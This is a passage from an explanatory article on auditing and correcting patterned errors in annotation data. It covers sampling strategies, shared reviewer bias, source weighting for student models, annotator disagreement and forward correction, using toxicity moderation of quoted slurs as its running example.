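An audit can also miss a patterned error altogether. If harmless comments that quote a slur make up 5% of a platform's comments, the chance that 50 random checks include none of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the platform needs 59 checks, or 299 if such comments make up only 1% of the total. The number of checks needed for that 95% chance is roughly three divided by the share of comments affected.

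A single mislabelled quotation looks like any other mistake, so finding one doesn't reveal a pattern. Checking 50 labels at random finds three or more mislabelled quotations only 46% of the time.

### Choosing which comments to check

If a platform chooses comments to check at random, most of the checks go to comments that nobody doubts. It can instead divide the comments into groups, called strata, and decide how many to check in each. It could group them by class, by a suspected error pattern, or by whether two moderators disagree.

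The true class is unknown until experts check a comment, so in practice the platform has to use the moderator's label to choose which comments to check. Choosing by label helps when one label is rare. If a moderator marks only 5% of comments as toxic, 50 random checks will include about two or three of them, too few to estimate how often that label is wrong.

The table shows how many errors due to the slur rule the experts can expect to find with each of several ways to choose 50 comments labelled by the slur-marking moderator. It uses the earlier figures, in which harmless comments that quote a slur are 10% of the total. The expected number of errors found can depend on the colleague who labelled the same comments.

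| Comments checked | Colleague is careful | Colleague also follows the slur rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 25 marked "toxic", 25 marked "not toxic" | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 25 with a slur, 25 without | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 50 with a slur | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 50 on which the two disagree | 28.4 | 0 |
| 25 on which they disagree, 25 on which they agree | 14.4 | 2.7 |

Dividing the comments by label does slightly worse than random sampling here, because this moderator marks 61% of comments as toxic. Checking only comments with a slur finds more than twice as many errors as random sampling, but it requires someone to suspect that the moderator mislabels those comments, and it would miss other kinds of mistakes, such as those about sarcasm.

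Using disagreement to choose which comments to check requires no such suspicion. It is by far the best guide when the colleague is careful, but it is useless when the colleague makes the same mistake. The even split in the last row is a reasonable choice for a platform that doesn't know which case it is in. Even if both moderators follow the slur rule, there is only a 6% chance that none of the 25 checks on agreed comments will reveal it.

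If a sample favours some strata, the platform has to weight the accuracy in each stratum by that stratum's share of all comments to estimate overall accuracy. The slur-marking moderator is right on 75% of comments with a slur and 95% of the others. Comments with a slur are 40% of the total, so overall accuracy is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 87%. If experts checked 40 comments with a slur and 10 without, the unweighted average would be about 79%.

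Stratifying improves the precision of that overall figure only slightly. With 25 checks in each stratum, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for 50 random checks. Its main benefit is showing where the errors are.

### Why checking only disagreements misleads

Medical researchers have long known about this problem. When a laboratory compares a new test with an imperfect older one, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against re-examining only the patients on whom the two tests differ. Its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests includes a worked example with 220 people.

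The two tests agree on 211 people and disagree on nine. A trusted reference test shows that the new test was right about eight of the nine. Both tests were wrong about seven of the 211, so the new test made eight mistakes in 220. An analyst who assumes that the tests were right whenever they agreed would count only one mistake, and would estimate the new test's sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it detects, at 98% when it is really 86%.

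The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy from only the cases on which the tests disagree. It says a laboratory must also check at least some of the cases on which they agree. Meier suggested this design in 1998, and *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* proposes a way to calculate accuracy from it.

The number of errors found in a sample can be scaled up to estimate the total. If experts checked 60 of the 211 agreed cases and found two joint errors, the estimate for all 211 would be 2 × 211/60, or about seven. With so few checks, anything from 2 to 24 would be plausible.

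Disagreement between models is still useful for choosing which answers to label. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) had two language models grade answers to riddles from many cultures. Human graders disagreed with each other on about 27% of the answers on which the models differed, more than eight times the rate for the rest, so the models' disagreements helped identify the difficult cases. But the models also shared about two-thirds of their errors, and a team that checked only disagreements would miss those. Choosing answers by low confidence is no safer, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that language models repeated another judge's confident errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, against about 121 expected.

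The choice of test items can also hide a pattern of errors. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends items whose answers are certain and which match the format and distribution of the rest of the work. These two aims can conflict. If the experts disagree about quoted slurs and the platform drops every comment they disagree about, the audit will contain only easy comments, on which the slur-marking moderator does well.

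### How many checks for each annotator?

Items with reference labels can also be mixed into the annotators' normal workload so that the platform can correct each person's labels, but each known item an annotator answers takes the place of a new one. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance between known and new items for numerical estimates such as prices, assuming that each worker's answer is the true value plus a personal bias and random noise.

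If the platform estimates each bias from the known items alone, the average squared error of the final answers is

(σ²/r)(1 + 1/k),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, r is the number of workers per new item and k is the number of known items per worker. A larger k improves the second factor but leaves less time for new items, which lowers r. The best k is close to the square root of the number of items each worker answers. Someone who answers 100 items should get about nine known ones.

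A method that estimates the biases and the answers together needs far fewer known items, and with very many items, one known item per worker is enough. It still needs some, because the labels alone cannot reveal that every worker's estimates are too high by the same amount. The reduction also depends on each worker's bias being the same for every item. The slur rule breaks that assumption, and Liu and colleagues warn that the joint method may do badly when its model is wrong.

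### When another review adds nothing

So far the platform has chosen its checks in advance. It could instead decide after each result whether to accept a label, ask for another review or pay for an expert. More reviews help only if correct and wrong labels would get different results.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) designed *JABER* (Joint Alias-Preserving Belief for Evidence Routing) around this problem. It keeps a probability for every combination of two unknowns: whether the current label is correct and whether a bias is affecting all the reviews of that item.

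Suppose a comment's label has a 70% chance of being correct, and there is a separate 30% chance that its reviewers share a bias. Biased reviewers pass any label with probability 0.9. Unbiased reviewers pass a correct label with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.2. Five reviewers in a row pass the label.

A platform that treats the reviews as independent and unbiased multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for each pass. The odds start at 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 and after five passes reach 2.33 × 4.5⁵, or about 4,300 to 1, a probability of 99.98%.

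The joint calculation compares three ways in which five passes could have come about:

- The label is correct: 0.7 × 0.9⁵ = 0.4133
- The label is wrong and the reviewers are biased: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9⁵ = 0.0531
- The label is wrong and the reviewers are unbiased: 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2⁵ = 0.0001

The probability that the label is correct is 0.4133 divided by the total, or 88.6%. The passes make a wrong label with unbiased reviewers very unlikely, but they can't rule out a wrong label with biased reviewers, who pass it exactly as often as a correct one.

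| Passes in a row | Probability correct if reviews are independent and unbiased | Probability correct under the joint model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 91.3% | 83.7% |
| 2 | 97.9% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 88.6% |

The ceiling is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.09), or 88.6%, however many reviewers pass the label. Knowing how common the bias is does not help unless the calculation also allows for its persistence. On average, reviewers pass a wrong label 41% of the time (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2). A platform that used this average but still treated the reviews as independent would calculate 99.2%.

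One opinion from outside the group can shift the probability that a label is correct further than five reviews from inside it could. If an expert who doesn't share the bias is right 95% of the time and agrees with the label, that probability rises from 88.6% to 99.3%. If the expert disagrees, it falls to 29%.

Yang and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. When the bias outweighs the reviewers' ability to recognise a correct label, a platform that ignores the bias assigns ever higher probability to a wrong label as reviews come in. A new label helps to distinguish the two explanations if the bias affects it differently from how it affects reviews.

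They also show that it is not enough to track the chance of a correct label and the chance of a bias separately, because both could be 50% in two different situations. If the label is probably either correct with unbiased reviewers or wrong with biased ones, a further review cannot tell these apart. If it is probably either correct with biased reviewers or wrong with unbiased ones, a further review is informative.

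### How much JABER saves

JABER assigns a cost to each review, new label and expert decision, and a larger cost to a wrong final answer. It then works backwards from the last step the budget allows to find the action with the lowest expected total cost. In simulations where a wrong final answer cost 80 times as much as a review, the total was 4.65% lower on average than for a version that tracked the two probabilities separately. The saving ranged from 0.6% to 13.2%, depending on how strongly the bias affected reviews and new labels. Planning several steps ahead reduced the total by 10.05% compared with planning one step ahead, or by 3.40% when a wrong final answer cost 20 times as much as a review.

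These simulations drew their data from the model that JABER assumes. Yang and colleagues also ran a test with real language models on 40 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They gave the reviewing models a potentially misleading background account of each claim and withheld it from a different model that acted as the final arbiter.

One claim was that *The Hobbit* did not come out on 21 September 1937. It did, so the starting label, "refuted", was correct, but the background account gave the date as 22 September. A review and a new label both followed the account, and the working label was changed to a wrong one. JABER estimated a 76% probability that the changed label was correct and sent the claim to the arbiter, which restored "refuted".

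JABER made no errors on the 40 claims. Neither did the version with separate probabilities, nor a simple rule that bought one new label and called the arbiter if it differed from the old one. JABER cost 2.67% less than the separate version and 30% less than the simple rule. The version that ignored shared bias made one error, too small a difference to mean much in 40 claims. A sequence of steps fixed in advance with JABER's model did exactly as well as JABER. With lower penalties for wrong and unresolved answers, JABER's total cost was 19% higher than the separate version's.

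The more useful lesson may come from the datasets where extra reviews didn't help. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, a test of models that judge other models' responses, later judgments supported correct first choices 68.8% of the time and wrong ones 68.5% of the time. Since they barely distinguished correct choices from wrong ones, accepting the first label was better than asking again.

A team can measure these two rates with reference labels before it pays for thousands of reviews. It needs such measurements to use JABER, because the ceiling depends on the assumed chance of a shared bias. If that chance were 5% instead of 30% in the example above, the ceiling would be 98%.

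### Which errors does the student inherit?

An audit measures how often a source is wrong, but a team training a model cares how good the model will be. Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that the most accurate source is not always the best one to learn from.

The student in this analysis is a model that predicts a number, such as a toxicity score, and its predictions depend linearly on its training labels. A linear layer trained by least squares on fixed features is one example. The student can represent only some patterns in the labels. If a moderator is stricter in the evening and more lenient in the morning, and none of the student's features reveal the time of day, these errors cancel out in training. But if one feature records whether a comment contains a slur, the student can learn an error that the moderator makes consistently on comments with slurs.

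For a least-squares student with plenty of data, the split is exact. If e is the source's error, Pe is the part that the student can represent and Qe is the rest, then

source's mean squared error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²,

student's mean squared error = A + ‖Pe‖²,

where A is the error that the student would have even with perfect labels. The student inherits Pe in full and drops Qe. It does better than its source if ‖Qe‖² is larger than A, which is one explanation for the weak-to-strong results discussed later. With several sources, e is the weighted average of their errors, with weights that add up to one.

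In one of Li and Cai's examples, A is 2 and the average error of the sources is 5, made up of a large part of 4 and a small part of 1. A student that can represent only the small part has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, while one that can represent only the large part has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the sources. An audit of the sources would give 5 in both cases.

Weighting sources by accuracy can therefore go badly wrong, because it gives little weight to a source whose large error the student would have dropped anyway. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a source's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular direction, but only 0.34 when they were structured. All their experiments are synthetic, so how often this matters in practice is unknown.

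### Two worlds with the same labels

Could a team work out the right weights from unlabelled data by training a student on each source and comparing the results? Li and Cai construct a case in which this is impossible. Each item has three features, u, z and v, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use u and z but not v. Two sources give the labels

g₁ = 2u + z + v and g₂ = −2u + z − v.

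The student drops v, so training on the first source gives 2u + z and training on the second gives −2u + z. The truth is either u/2 + v or its opposite, −u/2 − v. Without reference labels, everything the team can observe is the same in both cases.

| Mean squared error | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on source 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Source 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
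| Student trained on source 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Student with weights 5/8 and 3/8 | 2 | 3 |
| Student with weights 3/8 and 5/8 | 3 | 2 |
| Student with equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |

If source 1 has weight w, the student learns (4w − 2)u + z. The ideal coefficient of u is 1/2 in the first world and −1/2 in the second, so the best w is 5/8 in the first and 3/8 in the second. Using the best weights for the wrong world adds 1 to the student's error. Equal weights add 0.25 in either world, and no method can guarantee less without reference labels.

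In each world, one source is positively correlated with the truth and the other negatively, so the usual assumption that most sources beat chance doesn't help here. The team also cannot tell whether training a student is worthwhile, because a student trained on source 1 is worse than that source in the first world and better in the second.

### How many reference labels settle the choice?

The only missing information in this example is the coefficient of u in the truth. A team can estimate it by multiplying each reference label by that item's u and averaging the results. With n error-free reference labels, weights based on this estimate add 1/n to the student's error on average. Five labels are therefore enough to beat equal weights, and twenty reduce the expected added error to 0.05.

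The same reasoning extends to more sources. Reference labels only have to resolve the differences between the students that the sources would produce, and m sources allow at most m − 1 independent differences. Li and Cai prove that the expected extra error is at most

v²d/n,

where v² bounds the average squared size of what the reference labels still have to explain and d is the number of unresolved differences. No method can do much better in the worst case. With five sources, d is at most 4, so if v² is 1, eighty reference labels keep the expected extra error to 0.05. The number of features in the student does not enter the formula, which is why a few dozen labels can be enough to weight the sources for a large model.

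Outside knowledge can lower d further. If a team knows exactly how the sources were trained, it can calculate some of the differences without reference labels. If there are three or more sources and a version of conditional independence holds for what the student learns, only one number remains unknown. But unlabelled data cannot confirm either assumption, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt independence.

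Deciding whether the student will beat its sources is a separate question, and halving the performance gap between them quadruples the number of reference labels needed to answer it. Checking several mixtures of sources at once requires more labels only if the checks are really different. In a simulation, the number of labels needed for reliable answers stayed near 100 as the number of identical checks grew from 2 to 256, but rose from 175 to 749 when the checks were independent.

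A team could also ignore the sources and train on the reference labels alone. For normally distributed data, Li and Cai estimate that this becomes the better option at about

n = σ²(D − d)/R,

where σ² is the noise in the reference labels, D is roughly the number of independent patterns that the student would have to learn, and R is the error that remains with the best possible weights. If σ² is 1, D is 20, d is 4 and R is 0.1, the sources are worth using until the team has about 160 reference labels.

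These results cover squared error and students whose predictions are linear in the labels. They do not cover a language model that changes all its weights during training, so the label counts are at best a rough guide for such a model.

They also assume that the team draws its reference labels at random, so the labels can miss rare kinds of items, as in the plain audit. If a kind of item has probability p, n random labels miss it entirely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Li and Cai show that the same factor determines how much error remains on rare items even when the reference labels contain no noise. A team that suspects labeling errors in a particular group, such as comments that quote slurs, should reserve some of its reference labels for that group.

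## How can a mistaken source be told from one that legitimately differs?

Reference labels can show that a moderator disagrees with the experts on comments that quote a slur, but not why, and sometimes the experts are wrong. The platform needs to know the reason for the disagreement before it can respond. A moderator who misread the policy needs a clearer explanation, but one who understands it and objects to it will probably keep giving the same label.

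### Four causes of a stable disagreement

A moderator who always marks quoted slurs as toxic could have any of four reasons.

| Cause | Why the moderator marks the comment as toxic | Evidence for this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | The moderator thinks people who quote slurs are nearly always using the quotation as cover for abuse | A check of the original threads shows that most are objecting, and the moderator's labels change on learning this |
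| Different reading of the instructions | The moderator takes "toxic" to mean "contains toxic words" | The labels change once the policy states that quotations are exempt |
| Ambiguous item | The comment is too short to show whether the writer objects to the slur or approves of it | The moderator reports being unsure, and the label changes when the rest of the thread is visible |
| Different value judgment | The moderator knows the writer is objecting but thinks readers should not have to see the word | The label stays the same when the facts, policy and context are all clear |

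It is hardest to establish that a disagreement reflects a value judgment, because a stubborn false belief would also survive every check. When a comment contains a slur, it helps to ask separately how the comment uses it and whether the platform should remove the comment, much as *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* did. A moderator may recognise that the writer is objecting to the slur and still want the comment removed.

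Whether a label is an error depends on what the platform asked. A moderator who flags a quotation out of dislike for the platform's policy gives a wrong answer to "Does this comment break our policy?" but a truthful answer to "Do you find this comment toxic?"

Chew and colleagues' model includes a term for an annotator's own reading of an item, which they intend to represent legitimate differences in interpretation. A firmly held misunderstanding would show up in the same term, so telling the two apart requires evidence beyond the labels.

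### Asking annotators to review their reasons

The reasons people give for their labels are one source of such evidence. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave four annotators 500 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Annotators could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the labels and reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each reason made sense. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason for it.

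By this test, 188 of the 500 items had at least one error. Removing the labels and reasons that annotators had rejected in their own work raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. But the average number of different labels per item fell only from 1.76 to 1.50, so by the annotators' own standards, much of the disagreement was not error. Both the error rate and the remaining variety of labels are probably higher than in ordinary data, because all the items came from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

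An annotator's colleagues may accept reasoning that the annotator later rejects. In one item, the first sentence stated that the price of a newspaper insert might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction, but rejected that reasoning in the second round because a minimum price doesn't limit the maximum. Two of the other three annotators accepted the reasoning. Keeping only the labels and reasons that at least two colleagues approved raised agreement to 0.69, but this is still a majority vote, so it can keep a mistake that most annotators share.

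Chew and colleagues analysed the same data and found that where errors seem to come from depends on how error is defined. When they counted departures from the consensus as errors, the odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous items than for other items. When they instead counted labels that the annotator later rejected, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items. Under the second definition, the variation between items almost disappeared, while the standard deviation between annotators rose from 0.30 to 1.19. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items. The variation between annotators may also reflect how willing each of the four annotators was to admit a mistake.

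Self-review works best on slips and hasty reasoning. A moderator who believes in the slur rule would reread their own reason, "this comment contains a slur", a month later and still agree with it. The written reason is still useful because it shows the platform which rule the moderator is following.

### Changing the instructions or the context

The next step is to change what annotators know and see whether their labels change. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tried this with toxicity ratings of online comments, measuring how unsure each person was separately from how much people differed from each other. For the 10% of comments that individuals found most ambiguous, adding context reduced the ambiguity by 25.7%. For the 10% on which people differed most, guidelines developed through group discussion reduced the differences by 11.2%.

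Similar guidelines reduced differences by 22.2% when annotators rated how similar two words are. Disagreements about toxicity may involve values that guidelines can't settle, although two tasks are too few to establish this. Context doesn't resolve every dispute, because people who understand a comment can still disagree about whether it is acceptable. Adding context to every comment increased disagreement about toxicity by 3.5%.

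Clarifying instructions can settle a dispute about them only if the platform has decided what it wants. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* quotes a 2023 TikTok policy that covers retaliatory harassment but excludes "non-harassing counter speech". Under such a rule, a moderator who marks a civil objection to a slur as a violation has misapplied the policy, whatever the moderator's own view.

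A change of label after clarification is not conclusive either. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in the survey *Beyond Consensus: Perspectivist Modeling and Evaluation of Annotator Disagreement in NLP*, cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A platform therefore needs a comparison group that relabels the comments without the clarification. If 25% of the labels change in that group, a 30% change after clarification is weak evidence that the original instructions caused the problem.

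### One correct answer or a range of answers?

Truth-inference models such as Dawid-Skene and MACE assume that every item has one true label. As Xu and Jurgens point out, these models therefore attribute disagreement to the annotators' unreliability rather than to ambiguity in the item. On this view, the reference label is an estimate of the true label, and the purpose of collecting more labels is to improve that estimate.

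Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts that a question has one correct answer when people largely agree on it, such as whether a photograph contains a bird. But a question like "Is this comment toxic?", Plank argues, often has more than one defensible answer. Plank calls this "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, go further and argue that, outside mathematics, truth is relative and depends mostly on agreement.

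If annotators' disagreement about a comment is legitimate, the reference for that comment is the spread of labels that a population would give it. When 70% of people find a comment toxic, 70% is the correct answer, and a plain "toxic" loses information. This spread depends on whose labels are included, and measuring it takes many labels. In Aroyo and Welty's work on medical sentences, it became stable at about 15 annotators per sentence.

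Aroyo and Welty also object to the usual remedy for disagreement, writing more detailed guidelines. Their example is a sentence stating that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". One set of guidelines required annotators to record that Lewinsky was located in the capital, although a natural reading is that she had left it. Annotators who followed the guidelines would agree on a doubtful answer. This objection is weaker for a moderation policy, because a platform is entitled to define what it will remove.

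Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, apply the same view to training. On three datasets, they compared classifiers trained on the full spread of labels with classifiers trained on the majority label. Those trained on the full spread came 32% closer to the annotators' spread on average, measured by KL divergence, with no significant loss of accuracy. This shows that a model can learn the spread, but not that the spread is the right target, because the study also used the annotators' labels to evaluate the classifiers.

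A team can train a model to predict the full spread of annotators' labels without changing the loss function. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows that drawing one annotator's label at random for each item in each pass through the data gives the same expected loss as training on the full spread. With cross-entropy, both methods train the model to reproduce the share of annotators who chose each label, whereas a majority vote discards those shares.

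Accepting the spread of labels as it stands can preserve annotators' mistakes. If most moderators follow the slur rule, for example, a model that reproduces their labels also learns their misunderstanding. Plank agrees that some variation is error and calls for a theory that distinguishes errors from hard cases.

Aroyo and Welty's practical test treats annotators as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and generally don't agree with anyone else either. They report that their measures identify low-quality workers with more than 90% effectiveness. But moderators who share the slur rule agree with each other, so the test would not flag them as low quality.

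Chew and colleagues propose a way to tell which view suits a task. Annotators judge whether each other's labels are valid, and a statistical model divides the variation in their verdicts among the item, the labeller, the judge, and the pairing of labeller and judge. If most of the variation comes from the items, it is reasonable to assume a single answer with some hard cases. If most comes from individual labellers and pairings, the annotators probably hold several stable interpretations. However, moderators who follow the slur rule would also approve each other's labels, so this method can detect rival camps but can't show which is mistaken.

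### Why people prefer different responses

The same dispute affects how developers train chatbots. Many pay people to compare two responses to a request, then use their choices to train a reward model, which scores new responses. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets of such comparisons: MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Annotators favoured different responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which no one had more than a slight preference.

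The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
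| Request open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes are differences of taste or ambiguous requests. A factual check could settle some disagreements in the last row, where one annotator may have missed a false statement that another noticed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error.

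The evidence for that conclusion is indirect, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the annotators for their reasons. When three researchers classified the same pairs, their agreement was moderate (kappa just under 0.6). The scheme also has no category for carelessness, so a random choice between a long and a short response would look like a preference about length.

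Standard tools treat contested comparisons much like settled ones. On MultiPref, a language model acting as judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs where people disagreed and 73.1% of the pairs where they agreed. The size of the gap between ordinary reward models' scores for the two responses identified contested pairs no better than chance.

### Separate answers for separate groups

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to remove careless labels without removing real differences between groups. Their model extends MACE by giving every group of annotators its own true label for each item. The probability that annotator j, who belongs to group k, gives label l to item i is

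θⱼ × [1 if l = Tᵢₖ, otherwise 0] + (1 − θⱼ) × ξⱼ(l).

Tᵢₖ is the group's true label for the item. As in MACE, the annotator's competence, θⱼ, is the probability of giving the true label deliberately, and ξⱼ describes the annotator's guesses. The model estimates all these quantities together, but it requires each annotator's group as input.

Suppose four moderators from group A mark a comment "not toxic" and one from group B marks it "toxic". Each has a competence of 0.9 and otherwise guesses evenly between the labels, so each gives their group's answer 95% of the time. MACE, which allows only one answer, would put the odds at about 6,900 to 1 that the comment is not toxic. NUTMEG gives even higher odds of "not toxic" for group A, but estimates a 95% chance that group B's answer is "toxic".

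The difference also affects how the models rate people. If group B differs from group A on 20% of the items, a member of group B who never guesses matches the majority's answer on only 80% of them. MACE would estimate this person's competence at about 0.6 instead of 1.

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on synthetic data with 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. The data had 500 items, each with two possible labels and five annotations. They varied the share of divisive items, on which the two groups have opposite answers, from 0 to 100%. They also varied the average rate of guessing, which they call spamming, from 0 to 25%.

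Majority voting, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two similar methods recovered fewer of the minority's answers as divisive items became more common, which was inevitable because they produce only one answer per item. NUTMEG recovered most of the answers of both groups, and raising the guessing rate from 0 to 25% lowered its accuracy for the minority by only about 4% on average. Its competence estimates correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. But when few items were divisive, NUTMEG overestimated their number, so it can treat random errors as a difference between groups.

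Recovering a small group's answers takes many more labels per item. In a second simulation, 20% of the items were divisive and annotators guessed 10% of the time. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough for NUTMEG to recover 92% of the minority's answers. Copying the majority's true answers would get 80% of the minority's answers right. When the minority made up 10% of annotators, reaching 92% would take more than 15 labels per item. Even with 15 labels, nearly one item in five would have none from the minority.

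In these simulations, everyone in a group shares the same true answer, as NUTMEG assumes, but real groups are less uniform. Ivey and colleagues also used a dataset of politeness and offensiveness ratings that records annotators' gender, age, race and education. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's spread of answers better than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues suggest that people in the same demographic group disagreed about, for example, whether an encouraging comment with vulgar language is offensive.

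On the moderation platform, the groups could be the training courses that moderators attended. If one course taught moderators to label quoted slurs as toxic, NUTMEG would estimate "toxic" as that group's true answer for those slurs and rate its members as highly competent. NUTMEG can distinguish a stable difference from guessing, but the platform would still have to find out whether the course was wrong.

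### Asking what other people would answer

In *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024) tried to reduce group differences by changing the question. They asked 1,590 American Democrats and Republicans to rate, from 0 to 1, how much they agreed that a political statement was an argument under a given definition. Participants then predicted the average rating by other people. Jakobsen and colleagues propose using these predictions as labels, whereas Prelec and colleagues compare such predictions with the votes to find an answer that is more popular than expected.

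In the larger experiment, participants predicted the average for a group with equal numbers from each party. The gap between the parties' median answers fell from 0.15 to 0.02 for statements with a Democratic slant, and from 0.14 to 0.01 for those with a Republican slant. In a smaller experiment, participants predicted each party's ratings separately, and gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 both fell to 0.01.

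The two parties' predictions can be closer together than their ratings and still be inaccurate. For the Democratic statements in the larger experiment, Democrats' average rating was 0.72 and Republicans' was 0.62, but their average predictions were 0.59 and 0.56. Both predictions were lower than either party's actual rating, largely because people exaggerated how strongly Republicans would reject the statements. Asking for predictions narrowed the difference between the parties but introduced an error that both made. The predictions were also further than the ratings from the researchers' view that all the statements met the definition of an argument.

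Predictions can still be useful when labels are scarce. They varied less from person to person than direct ratings did. With fewer than 19 annotators per statement, the average prediction was also closer to the whole sample's average rating than the average of a similar number of direct ratings was. But this evidence comes from four statements that the researchers chose because a pilot study had found partisan differences on them.

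### When the reference is wrong

Aroyo and Welty describe a case in which medical experts made the patterned errors. Annotators had to identify the relation, such as "causes" or "treats", that a sentence expressed between two medical terms. Such projects usually rely on experts for their reference labels. But when the experts knew from their training that a relation was true, they were far more likely than lay annotators to mark it in a sentence that did not express it.

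One sentence described the first physician "to identify the relationship between" haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. The experts marked the relation as "causes", which is medically correct, but the sentence mentions only a relationship. The lay annotators marked no relation, which was the right answer to the question.

The gap was largest for the relation "associated with", on which the lay annotators' accuracy was 0.87 and the experts' was 0.31. Over all relations, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 0.81 and 0.79, and the experts did better on several, including "symptom" (0.79 against the lay annotators' 0.63). Aroyo and Welty do not state what standard they used to measure accuracy, so these figures are less reliable than their account of how the experts went wrong.

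A project that used the experts' labels as its reference would have penalised the lay annotators for reading the sentences correctly. The experts had read the task differently but had no false beliefs about medicine, so checking their labels against medical facts would not have revealed the problem. Asking them to point to the words that expressed each relation would probably have revealed it.

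## How should training use a source that is known to err in a pattern?

Suppose the platform knows that some of its moderators follow the slur rule and that the rule is a mistake. It could discard their labels, give them less weight, use each moderator's confusion matrix to correct for their errors, or add a model component that learns how each moderator labels. These options differ in how much useful information they keep from the labels.

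### Discarding and reweighting

Discarding a source makes sense when its labels carry no information, as with a moderator who approves every comment without reading it. Discarding the slur-marking moderators would waste useful labels, because they are as accurate as their careful colleagues on the 60% of comments that contain no slur.

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each label by a number that depends on its source, so the model learns weighted label shares. If six moderators in ten follow the slur rule, 62% of the labels on harmless comments that quote a slur are "toxic". Halving the weight of those six moderators lowers the weighted share to 46%, so the model's most probable label becomes the correct one, "not toxic".

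But the moderators' overall accuracy is no reason to halve their weight. They are right on 87% of comments, against 95% for the careful ones. The log-odds weights used earlier for voting would give them 0.65 of a careful moderator's weight, which leaves the share at 52%. Using a single weight for all comments also reduces their influence on comments without slurs, where there is nothing to correct.

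### Forward correction

A confusion matrix allows a different approach, in which the model predicts what the source will say and not only what is true. Take a source that marks 40% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones as toxic. If the model gives a comment a probability of 0.8 of being toxic, it should expect a "toxic" label from this source with probability

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

Forward correction, which Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, developed for deep networks, computes the loss from this expected probability:

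loss = −log Σₖ θ(l|k) p(k|x),

where l is the label the source gave, p(k|x) is the model's probability for class k, and θ(l|k) is the entry in the source's confusion matrix. At prediction time, the platform uses p and leaves the matrix out.

Without correction, a model trained on this source would classify every comment as harmless, because even a blatantly toxic comment gets a "toxic" label only 40% of the time. The correction accounts for how often the source gives a "toxic" label, which is 40% of the time for a comment that is certainly toxic and 10% for a harmless one. A 34% share of "toxic" labels then corresponds to a probability of (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.8 that the comment is toxic.

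The correction also changes how far each label moves the model's estimate. Ordinary cross-entropy moves the probability of "toxic" towards 1 after a "toxic" label and towards 0 after a "not toxic" one. Under forward correction, the target is the probability that the comment is toxic given the model's current estimate and the label. In this example, a "toxic" label moves the estimate from 0.80 towards 0.32/0.34 = 0.94, while a "not toxic" label moves it only towards 0.48/0.66 = 0.73, because this source misses most toxic comments.

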